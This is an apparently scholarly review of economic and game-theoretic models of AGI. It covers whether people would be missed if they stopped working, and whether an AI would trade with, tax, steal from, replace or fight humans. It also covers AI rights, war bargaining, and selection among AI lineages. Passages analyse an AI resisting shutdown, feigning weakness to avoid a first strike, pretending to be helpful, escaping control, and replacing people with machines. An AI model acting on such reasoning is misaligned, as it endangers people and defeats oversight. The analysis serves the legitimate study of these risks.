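Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks how much an economy with AGI would lose if people stopped working. In his model, which Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out in full, compute means the computing resources of the whole economy. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and he assumes that compute grows without limit. For any kind of work,

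work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. For physical work, the computers control machines, and compute stands for a bundle of computing and energy. Therapy might have a very high α because people value a human therapist, but Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

Total output depends on how much of each kind of work the economy does, and doubling every kind doubles output. Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when that work also grows or its price rises forever. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever without either. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and says the work of academic economists may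 be supplementary too.

In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. If AI did only some kinds and people did the rest, AI's part would grow with compute while the human part stayed fixed. More of the work left to people would then become valuable enough to justify spending compute on it. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both partners to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods.

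Suppose an economy has 100 units of human labour and two kinds of work, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each kind done. Initially, one unit of compute can replace one unit of labour in the first kind of work but not in the second, so people do all of the second.

| What AI can do | Compute | Output with people | Output without people | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
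| First kind of work only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both kinds | 10,000 | 5,050 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Both kinds | 1,000,000 | 500,050 | 500,000 | 50 |

In the first row, output depends on compute multiplied by labour, so it is zero without people. Once AI can do both kinds of work, the economy has 10,100 units of compute and labour combined, and output is highest when they are split evenly between the two kinds of work. Compute and labour now add together, so removing people reduces output by 50 units, however much compute there is.

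Restrepo proves that the same thing happens in any economy that meets his assumptions. He measures each skill in compute-equivalent units, which are the compute it would take to replace a person with that skill at the most compute-intensive task they can do. In the long run,

output = A × (Q + H) + N

Q is compute, and A is output per unit of compute. H is the skill of people working alongside AI, measured in compute-equivalent units. N is people's output in skills where the most compute-intensive tasks are supplementary work that AI leaves to them. N must be smaller than what compute could produce in their place, or AI would do that work as well. Removing all human labour would reduce output by A × H + N. If population and skills stay fixed, that loss is capped, while output keeps growing.

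Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Better technology then raises the output of both people and compute, so wages keep rising and the loss from removing people no longer has an upper limit. Labour's share of output still falls to zero, because compute grows while the workforce stays the same size.

His figures suggest that labour's share of output could become tiny. He measures compute in flops, or calculations per second, and estimates a human brain's compute at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ flops. Eight billion brains would total at most 8 × 10²⁷. He cites an estimate that total compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ flops. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶. Even if it took a billion times as much, the share would be less than one part in 10¹⁷.

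That limit is very distant. Restrepo puts all of today's computers at about 10²¹ flops, far less than eight billion brains even on his lowest estimate. Compute would have to grow about 800,000-fold on the lowest estimate for the brain, and 800 million-fold on the highest, before labour's share was certain to fall below 1 per cent. If compute doubled every year, that would take about 20 years on the lowest estimate and 30 on the highest.

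Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin connect his paper to the old question of whether AGI would want to keep people around, given that we might be as weak compared to it as ants are compared to us.

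### Why a small loss is still a loss

In every row of the example, Restrepo's model gives higher output with people than without them, so it does not show that an AI would gain from their absence. People add to output because each worker frees some compute for other uses, and compute is always scarce. Wages stay above zero for the same reason. The model also leaves out the land and energy that people use, so an AI could gain from their disappearance only if we added those resources to the model.

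The model assumes abundant compute. It applies to an economy where machines can already do everything essential, including producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. If an AI removed people before machines could do all this, output would be zero, as in the first row of the example.

Restrepo also measures output by its value to people. Fradkin points out that humans and AI systems might value things like space exploration very differently, and Benzell replies that he read the paper as only about human welfare. If people disappeared, nobody would need the food, hotels or concerts they now provide for one another. An AI might have no use for that work, in which case human labour would be worth even less to it than Restrepo's formula implies. But it might also have no use for much of what the computers produce, so labour's share of the human economy is a poor measure of what people are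 worth to an AI.

### Objections to the model

The most detailed criticism of Restrepo's paper is *Discussion*, a response by Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025). They doubt that compute could ever replace an athlete, because people watch sport for the human struggle. But they don't think this matters much for growth, because AI would only have to do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing. That is easier than doing every kind, so their objection makes Restrepo's conclusion easier to reach.

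Thompson and colleagues make a more serious point about raw materials. Restrepo treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs, but rare earth minerals might limit growth however much compute there is. AI would then have to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. They also object that Restrepo uses the same formula for how goods are produced and how much consumers value them. As people get richer, they want different things and may already have enough of some goods, so doubling everything would not necessarily double its value.

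They are also less sure than Restrepo that workers would benefit. He argues that total wages can't fall below what they would be in an economy without AI, because workers could always set up an area without AGI and carry on as before. But today's economy already has a lot of automation, and moving from there to full automation might leave workers worse off. In the two-task example, a unit of labour earns 5 while only people can do the second kind of work, and 0.5 once AI can do both. It would also have earned 0.5 without any computers, so Restrepo's claim is true even though wages have fallen by 90 per cent.

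Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if workers need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete with AI for them. He expects the harm to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Benzell finds the argument naive because people can go off to the forest and make what they need only if a powerful AI has not already taken the wood. Still, he thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI. People can rely on Restrepo's argument, as on Ricardo's theorem, only if others leave them alone with enough to live on.

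Finally, Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Even so, AI may be able to do a job long before it is cheaper than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

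Robots may take longer still. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's assumption that compute can replace people at everything. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, often take computers far more calculation than reasoning does. In Bara's example, compute grows by about 22 per cent a year, and AI can take over thinking work after about 12 years but physical work only after about 92. If compute doubled every year, those times would fall to about 3 and 27 years. The example covers only half a million full-time workers, and replacing billions would take longer.

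If machines can never do some essential physical task, Bara finds that labour keeps a fixed share of income, which is half in his example. That share greatly understates what people would be worth, because his formula multiplies physical work by thinking work, so output without people would be zero. A single job that machines cannot do would protect people better than a large share of total wages, as long as the AI had a use for that job.

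*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people might keep a different job, checking what AI does. It argues that as machines do more of the work, growth will be limited by the human time available to verify that work and take responsibility for it. That could keep people valuable in an economy that serves people. But a misaligned AI would check its work against its own goals, and it wouldn't necessarily need people for that.

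### Output against upkeep

A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI is a perfect substitute for people and takes fewer physical resources than keeping a person alive and productive, it would make more sense to get rid of the people and use those resources for more AI. Another commenter replies that this is a very big "if", because an AI can beat people at a narrowly defined job without being able to replace them.

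Both commenters are discussing the same test. An AI has reason to keep a person for their work only if

value of the person's output > value of the resources the person uses + cost of dealing with the person

where the AI's own goals determine each value. Comparative advantage can't tell us whether a person passes, because it leaves out the resources they use. Nor can a positive wage, unless it covers everything that person needs.

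A person's work is worth no more to the AI than the resources the AI would need to get the same result another way. If the job is essential and no machine can do it, the work could be worth a great deal. Once a machine can do the job, the work is worth at most the resources needed to build and run the machine.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how efficient an AI's hardware would have to be to use less energy than a person. A brain that does between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, in a body that runs on 100 watts, does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ calculations per joule. If an AI needed as many calculations as a brain to do the same work, its hardware would have to be at least that efficient. In practice, less efficient hardware could still use less energy than a person, because people work for only part of the day and use energy for farming, heating and transport as well as for their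 bodies. The AI might also need far fewer calculations than a brain to do the same work.

The more energy an AI has, the less the energy people use would matter to it. But their work would also matter less if the AI could use some of its energy to do that work itself. Having plenty of energy therefore wouldn't necessarily make people more worth keeping for their work.

The value of human work may also differ from person to person. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would not need eight billion of them. It would have reason to keep the crews and the people who feed, treat and train them, but that need would give it no reason to keep anyone else.

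## When a stronger party trades, taxes or takes

If people make something that an AI wants, the AI could pay for it or, if it is strong enough, take it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) works out which it would choose, using ideas that economists developed to study bandits and dictators. (This Thompson is an economist at the University of Mississippi, not the Neil Thompson who criticised Restrepo's model.) His imaginary AI wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own.

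### Punishment and flight

Thompson starts with an AI that people can still punish. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to respond. Stealing is the AI's best option if people do nothing, but its worst if they take the zinc back and fine the AI or limit its electricity. People will respond only if the theft hurts them more than punishing it would. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and punishing it does them 4, they will punish it, and an AI that expects this will buy the zinc. If punishing it does them 15, they will tolerate the theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive. An AI could exploit this by stealing so little at a time that no single theft was worth punishing. People would then have to punish small thefts to discourage later ones, even though each punishment would hurt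 them more than the theft itself.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything this year, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's area, and the AI gets less in every later year. It may do better by taking less, so that people stay. This protects people only if they can move and some rival would take less from them than the local AI does. Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be kinder. If the AIs agreed to treat people equally badly, people would gain nothing by leaving.

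### A ruler with a lasting stake

In the next case, a single AI dominates and people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an argument about dictators from the economist Mancur Olson. A secure ruler has a stake in everything his subjects produce. If he takes it all, they have no reason to produce much next year, so he may end up richer by taxing them.

Let S be the AI's haul in the first year if it steals, s its haul in each later year, and T what it collects each year if it taxes instead. The weight it gives to next year is δ, so if δ is 0.9, ten units of zinc next year are worth nine now. Taxing for ever is worth

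T + δT + δ²T + … = T ÷ (1 − δ)

and stealing for ever is worth

S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S − T is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by stealing, and S − s is how much its haul falls afterwards. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.5, taxing and stealing are both worth 12. The same condition holds when people can flee, where s is what the AI can still take after they move.

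Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. He thinks it might even commit to a fixed tax so that people would feel safe producing more. But an AI's patience also depends on how secure its power is. Suppose it gives next year a weight of 0.95 but thinks there is an even chance that it will have lost control of people by then. Its δ is effectively 0.475 (half of 0.95), and in this example it would steal. An AI that had just seized power might be in this position.

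In this model, even a patient ruler never pays for zinc, because taxing always brings in more than trading. The ruler leaves people just enough to make it worth continuing to work.

### Payment in advance

In the case Thompson considers bleakest, an AI gets only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because several AI systems have shaky claims to it. Such an AI has no future taxes to protect, so it would steal any surplus it found. Thompson's solution comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI must then either ignore them or pay now for zinc that they will make later. If the deal would be worth 8 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay in advance as long as it values a unit on delivery at least 0.75 times as much as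 a unit today.

Thompson says people are worse off here than under a permanent ruler, but the payoffs in his model suggest they are better off if the AI is patient enough to pay. They get the full benefit of trade, whereas the ruler's subjects pay tax and get nothing back. The main difference is that Thompson lets people here decide how much to produce before the AI acts. An AI that could force them to work would take that choice away. The AI in the model also can't pay in advance and then take the payment back.

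Thompson briefly discusses forced labour. He treats a slave-owning AI much like a taxing one, since it owns what people produce without paying the market price. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education when these raised their long-term output, and would avoid torture when torture lowered it. These incentives give the owner no reason to keep anyone too old or ill to work.

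### Machines in place of taxpayers

Thompson's AI can trade, tax or steal, but it can't build machines to make the zinc itself. Suppose we give it that option. This year it seizes everything, which brings in S, and spends K on machines that take over the land and supplies people were using. From next year, the machines produce R a year after paying for their own upkeep. Compared with taxing, the AI is worse off this year by K − (S − T), but better off by R − T in every later year. Replacement therefore beats taxation if

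δ(R − T) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ K − (S − T)

If K is 20, R is 10 and the other numbers stay the same, replacement leaves the AI 16 worse off this year and 4 better off in each later year. It is the better choice if δ is at least 0.8.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Value of stealing | Value of taxing | Value of replacing people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | −3.3 | Steal |
| 0.6 | 13 | 15 | 5 | Tax |
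| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 80 | Replace |

In Thompson's model, patience protects people, but it can have the opposite effect once the AI can replace them with machines. A moderately patient AI still taxes people, but a very patient one builds the machines, because the one-off cost matters little to it compared with a gain it expects to last for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the AI in this example would replace people even if the machines cost 84, or fourteen years' tax.

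Patience has this effect only if the machines yield more than the tax. If R were equal to T, replacement would benefit the AI only if the machines required no more zinc than the extra 4 it gets by seizing everything in the first year. Thompson's argument that comparative advantage would keep people useful leaves out the land and food they use, which would go to the machines here.

As technology improves, R is likely to rise and K to fall. If K fell from 20 to 10, replacing people would be worthwhile for any AI with a δ of at least 0.6. An AI with a δ of 0.7 would then switch from taxing people to replacing them, even though its goals and patience hadn't changed. People who saw this coming would have less reason to invest and more reason to resist, which might make the AI act sooner.

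The machines would be using the land and supplies that had kept the replaced workers alive, so the workers would survive only if the AI left them enough to live on. It might do so if it cared about them even slightly, a possibility that is not included in this calculation.

Once the machines could also maintain themselves and run everything else the AI relied on, the AI would need nothing from people. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from them, but its activities might still harm them, as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours. He suggests that people could bribe it to do less damage if the bargain was easy enough to define and enforce, and notes that they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater damage. But greater damage wouldn't make them more able to pay. Thompson's self-sufficient AI is indifferent to what people own, so it is hard to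 see what they could offer it, and if it did want something of theirs, it could take it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient. If machines can replace people, a patient AI may be just as dangerous, because it has more reason to take people's land permanently.

### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

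Thompson mostly considers AI systems that people have no hope of fighting. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an AI of roughly human power, which might defeat people or lose to them. The law treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Governments would probably take the company's side. The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

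Salib and Goldstein model this as a choice between leaving the other side alone and attacking it, that is, trying to disempower it permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side attacks, attacking back is worth 1,000 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the other side does nothing, attacking is worth 5,000 and doing nothing is worth 3,000. So both sides attack and each gets 1,000, when each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

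Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing left to lose. A right not to be deleted would give it something to lose, but they think this would be too fragile. To exploit the AI while treating it well enough that it prefers obeying to fighting, people must leave it more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. Otherwise they would do better to leave it alone, and then it would attack. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The AI would also doubt that people would go on respecting a right that cost them money and brought them no benefit.

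Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged them. Courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time, but not a contract not to destroy humanity, since the court might not survive a breach. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property, as they do in Thompson's first case.

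This comparison ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the two sides are patient enough. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade, but with one deal a year it would have to discount it by less than 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals, so trade might well be frequent enough. But they also keep the reward for attacking at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, when in practice there would be more to steal in a richer world.

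The trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would want to attack then, so each would want to attack just before the other did, and so on back to the start. An AI that expected to become self-sufficient on a particular date would be close to this situation. Even with endless trade, the best response to an attack is to attack, because attacking is worth 1,000 and doing nothing is worth 0. Rights could make peace the best outcome for both sides, but each would still have to believe that the other wanted peace.

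There is some evidence that trade makes people less likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies are about people dealing with other people, and neither side could replace the other with machines that needed fewer resources.

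Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal may not work with an AI that could reliably overpower humanity, since it might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Like Thompson, they rely on comparative advantage, and so they expect many highly capable systems to fall short of that level. They also consider the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but argue that where rights made a difference, they would on balance reduce the danger.

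### Why the two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies should usually find a deal they both prefer to fighting. In the 2025 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a model of war by the political scientist James Fearon to ask why people and AI might fail to find one. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 per cent is therefore better for both than war.

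This reasoning fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent of the total from fighting. A peace deal would have to give them 112 per cent between them, which is impossible. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between people and AI, because they have never fought a war and a score on a test of AI ability can't be converted into a chance of victory. AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people, and people may be overconfident because they are used to AI that obeys. Each side would also have reason to bluff.

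Exchanging information might help. Earlier research showed that computer agents can escape prisoner's dilemmas if they can inspect one another and commit to cooperating on certain conditions. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to agents with private information. It seems more promising for deals between AI systems than for deals with people, because a government has no source code for an AI to inspect, and people still understand little of what happens inside AI systems.

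Even if both sides knew the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein's main worry is that AI will keep getting stronger. Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance from next year on, and the winner controls the resources for ten years. As before, a war destroys a fifth of them. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each year's resources, or 5.6 years' worth. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting, so it has no reason to leave them more than 0.36 a year. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would get only 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 years' worth. The AI could promise to give them more later, but nothing would make it keep its promise.

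In this example, people are the ones with a reason to start the war. An AI that understood this might attack first, even if it would rather keep trading. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of a state acting before a rival could become stronger. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to governments and argues that there is a significant risk of war as one of them gets close to building a superintelligence.

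Sudden shifts in power are especially dangerous. Fearon argued that rational rivals may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually. But AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and Goldstein thinks AI that improves AI could make progress much faster. Some of what people and AI would most want to bargain over would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would weaken its position in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself.

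A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect limits that both recognise, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians, partly because if one side crosses them, the other can too. But AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. People also couldn't threaten to answer a biological attack in kind, since germs don't harm computers. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to defend.

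Goldstein's analysis, like his paper with Salib, covers only AI systems of roughly human power. He says a war between people and a vastly stronger AI would be more like someone stepping on an anthill. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, his online introduction to the paper, remarked that learning to negotiate with humans would solve only a small part of the ants' problem. But an AI might first have to pass through a stage when people could still stop it. It would then have reason to trade peacefully and to seem weaker than it was, so that people saw no need to strike first.

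## Whether competition among AI systems favours those that help humans

AI systems could come to help or harm people without working out what they stand to gain from trading with, taxing or attacking them. Companies copy some systems, retrain others and retire the rest, so behaviour that gets a system copied becomes more common. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this selection would be bad for people. He expected competition between companies and between armies to produce AI agents that deceive others and gain power. He also noted that selfish species usually do better than species that make sacrifices for others.

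In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, helpful behaviour can spread even though it slows a system's own growth, but only if people reliably rescue the systems that help them and AI can't easily rescue itself.

### Lineages and shared failures

The basic unit of the model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of an AI. A lineage is a group of instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as all the copies of one model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts three months to a year, so each human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

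In each generation, an instance earns resources, such as revenue, that can be used to create new instances. A self-directed instance uses all of its resources to copy itself. An aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people, such as public health work. "Aligned" here describes an instance's behaviour, whatever its goals. A lineage passes on its aligned share, the probability that any one of its instances will help.

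Instances of the same lineage also share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. Such a shared failure happens with probability p in each generation. Afterwards, an instance leaves successors only if people restore it (human restoration) or the lineage does so itself (autonomous restoration). People restore an aligned instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they restore only aligned instances, and if s is 0.5, they make no distinction.

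### Why dependence is not enough

Suppose one lineage does public health work, and healthier people build more data centres. Every lineage can use the data centres, including those that did not help. The helpful lineage has given up resources that its rivals kept, so it falls behind. If helping takes 5 per cent of its resources and people restore instances at random, a fully aligned lineage shrinks to about 8 per cent of its starting size, relative to a self-directed rival, within 50 generations.

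This is a serious problem for Butler's idea that machines would treat people kindly because they need them. All AI systems might need people and do better if people thrived, but each lineage would still do best by leaving the helping to others. For helpfulness to spread, people must give helpful lineages something that their rivals don't get.

### Helping as insurance

Aligned instances can gain that advantage if people restore them after a shared failure. Suppose such a failure happens once in 50 generations and helping takes 5 per cent of an instance's resources. After the failure, people restore every aligned instance, and each then leaves one successor, while the self-directed instances are lost. The table compares each lineage with one that never helps and never fails.

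| Aligned share | Relative size before the failure | Relative size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 15% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the failure, which wipes it out. The fully aligned lineage loses nothing in the failure but has already given up too much growth. The mixed lineage with a share of 0.4 ends up largest. Its mix works like partial insurance, though no member of the lineage has to understand that.

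When restoration is all that people offer, Lo and Zhao find that the share with the fastest long-run growth is

p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ r − (1 − p)(hA ÷ hH) ÷ r

where r = 2s − 1, hA is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and hH is people's capacity to restore it. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The formula applies when s is above 0.5. The opening term is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping is cheap. The middle term is the restoration that self-directed instances get because people misjudge them. The last term reflects the lineage's ability to do without human restoration.

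If p = 0.02, c = 0.05, targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself, the share is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40. If the lineage can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, the share falls to 0.40 − 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.20. It reaches zero when the lineage's ability to restore itself is about 41 per cent of people's, so an AI lineage could stop helping people long before it could replace them.

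Mistakes by people have a similar effect. If a lineage cannot restore itself at all, targeting accuracy must be above about 0.78 for any helping to survive. At an accuracy of 0.9, the share is about 0.28, but it falls to 0.03 if the lineage can restore itself a fifth as well as people can.

People can also reward helpful AI when nothing has failed, by giving it data, hardware or money. If B is the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally earns, full alignment wins whenever r × B is at least c. With c = 0.05, a reward of 5 per cent is enough if targeting is perfect, or 6.25 per cent if its accuracy is 0.9. Rewarding AI this way looks more promising than rescue because it doesn't depend on rare disasters, and it resembles what customers already do when they pay more for a useful product. But the reward has to keep up with what AI could earn without people, so if an instance earned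 a hundred times as much by itself, the reward would have to be a hundred times as large.

### How dependence wears away

A lineage can become less dependent on people by spending resources on its own repair systems instead of on helping people. Selection favours whichever produces more recovery for the same resources, and the switch is sudden. In the example with perfect targeting, a lineage spends 2 per cent of its resources on helping (0.40 × 0.05). Once its own repair systems produce more recovery, it spends the same 2 per cent on them and nothing on people. Its earlier helpfulness would give little warning of the change.

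AI can also become less dependent on people without any improvement in technology. Suppose a lineage can restore itself 1 per cent as well as people can, and the number of AI instances grows 41-fold while people's total capacity to restore them stays the same. Each instance can then expect a forty-first as much human help, so the ratio of self-restoration to human help rises from 0.01 to 0.41, and helping people no longer benefits the lineage. The loss of alignment is permanent if AI can keep growing without human restoration. If it can't, failures keep reducing its numbers, and in Lo and Zhao's simulation of this case alignment returns each time.

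Finally, people may stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful systems. Evaluating an AI takes effort, but if it leads to better behaviour, people who made no effort benefit too. In the example without autonomous restoration, if some people judge AI perfectly and everyone else restores it at random, helping disappears unless the careful group makes up more than 55 per cent of the population. Lo and Zhao show that selection eliminates careful people if they get no extra benefit from their effort. If they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, careful evaluation can spread, but usually only once enough people are already doing it.

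Lo and Zhao treat this care as a trait that people inherit, which is an odd way to describe decisions made by companies and governments. But the problem doesn't depend on inheritance. A company that pays for thorough evaluations has higher costs than a rival that skips them, and both benefit from safer AI.

### How much help people need

Some helpful behaviour could survive without being enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that

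human growth = growth without AI + exposure × (aligned share × benefit − self-directed share × harm)

Exposure is AI's influence on people, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them. If exposure can rise without limit, people need an aligned share of harm ÷ (benefit + harm). This share is 0.5 when helpful activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm. In the example, selection favours a share of only 0.40, even under perfect conditions.

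Suppose instead that people need a share of only 0.30, because helpful activity does a little over twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm. To reach that share with perfect targeting, autonomous restoration must stay below about 10 per cent of human capacity, rather than 41 per cent. With no autonomous restoration, targeting accuracy must be above about 0.92, rather than 0.78. When autonomous restoration is between 10 and 41 per cent, AI still does some good, but the human population shrinks towards zero if AI can outgrow it without human restoration.

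This decline can feed on itself if having fewer people means less capacity to restore AI, because AI then has less reason to help and the number of people falls further. The same feedback can work in people's favour if their numbers grow early on. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when the shared failures happened. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share of AI reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave people time. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation, while a run that ended in human decline had only one.

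### Fully dependent AI

The outcome is different if AI has no way to restore itself. As the human population shrinks, so does its capacity to restore AI, and each failure destroys more of the AI population. Harm to people then falls, and they begin to recover. Under the model's assumptions, such an AI cannot drive the human population to zero, even if it does too little good to keep that population growing. In one simulation, the two populations rise and fall repeatedly. This limit on harm doesn't require any AI to foresee its own collapse, so it offers some protection even from systems too short-sighted to follow the interdependence argument.

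It is still weak protection. People in the model can recover from however small a number, whereas a real population could become too small or scattered to survive. The harm in the model also fades as the AI population falls, but the harm from a ruined climate or an engineered disease wouldn't. Even a population that never reaches zero could lose most of its members.

### When penalties backfire

People now have more direct control over AI, because they decide which systems to deploy and fund. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that leaves any instance people judge to be self-directed with fewer successors. If people never made mistakes and AI couldn't cheat, competition would favour helpful instances whenever the penalty was larger than the number of successors an instance loses by helping. But a lineage might pretend to be helpful or copy itself where people have no control.

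In their example, helping reduces a lineage's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Lineages that really help grow fastest if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller penalty favours self-direction. A larger one favours pretending, because people still punish some helpful instances by mistake. If people misjudged only one instance in twenty, there would be no upper limit, and any penalty above about 11 per cent would work. This assumes that pretending doesn't become easier as AI improves.

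Good behaviour established through penalties may not last once the penalties end. Lo and Zhao simulate three cases in which people then keep restoring helpful instances but offer no other reward. With 50 AI generations in each human generation, the average aligned share stays at 0.87 or higher for the first human generation afterwards. It eventually falls to between 0.20 and 0.48, but typically takes 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People could easily mistake such a slow decline for lasting success.

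People may also lose the ability to impose penalties. Keeping skills that don't rely on AI takes effort and helps mainly when AI fails. In a further version of the model, the share of people who keep such skills equals the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation divided by the loss people take by keeping them. If the chance is 3 per cent and the loss is 30 per cent, only a tenth of people keep these skills. More reliable AI would lower that share, leaving people less able to control it.

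### Assumptions and missing data

The insurance effect requires instances within a lineage to choose independently, so that some help while others don't. Real copies of the same model may behave more alike. If every instance makes the same choice in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the earlier example, full alignment wins only if autonomous restoration is below about 9 per cent of human capacity, whereas some alignment survives up to 41 per cent when choices are independent. Even with no autonomous restoration, full alignment wins only if targeting accuracy is above about 0.93. Selection therefore favours alignment under fewer conditions when instances act together, but when it does, the aligned share is 1 instead of 0.40.

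Lo and Zhao also assume the growth equation for humans, rather than deriving it from how people and AI produce things or compete for food and energy. The equation can therefore show only what would follow if self-directed activity did harm and that harm grew with the amount of AI, not whether AI would in fact reduce the human population.

Lo and Zhao have not fitted the model to data. They tested 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose themselves, assuming no autonomous restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough alignment for people's needs in only 2.4 per cent of these combinations. Making any one of the four main ranges more favourable raised this share to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent. With the original ranges and a normal-time reward of 20 per cent, the share was 36.4 per cent. Lo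 and Zhao warn that these figures are not probabilities of what will happen.

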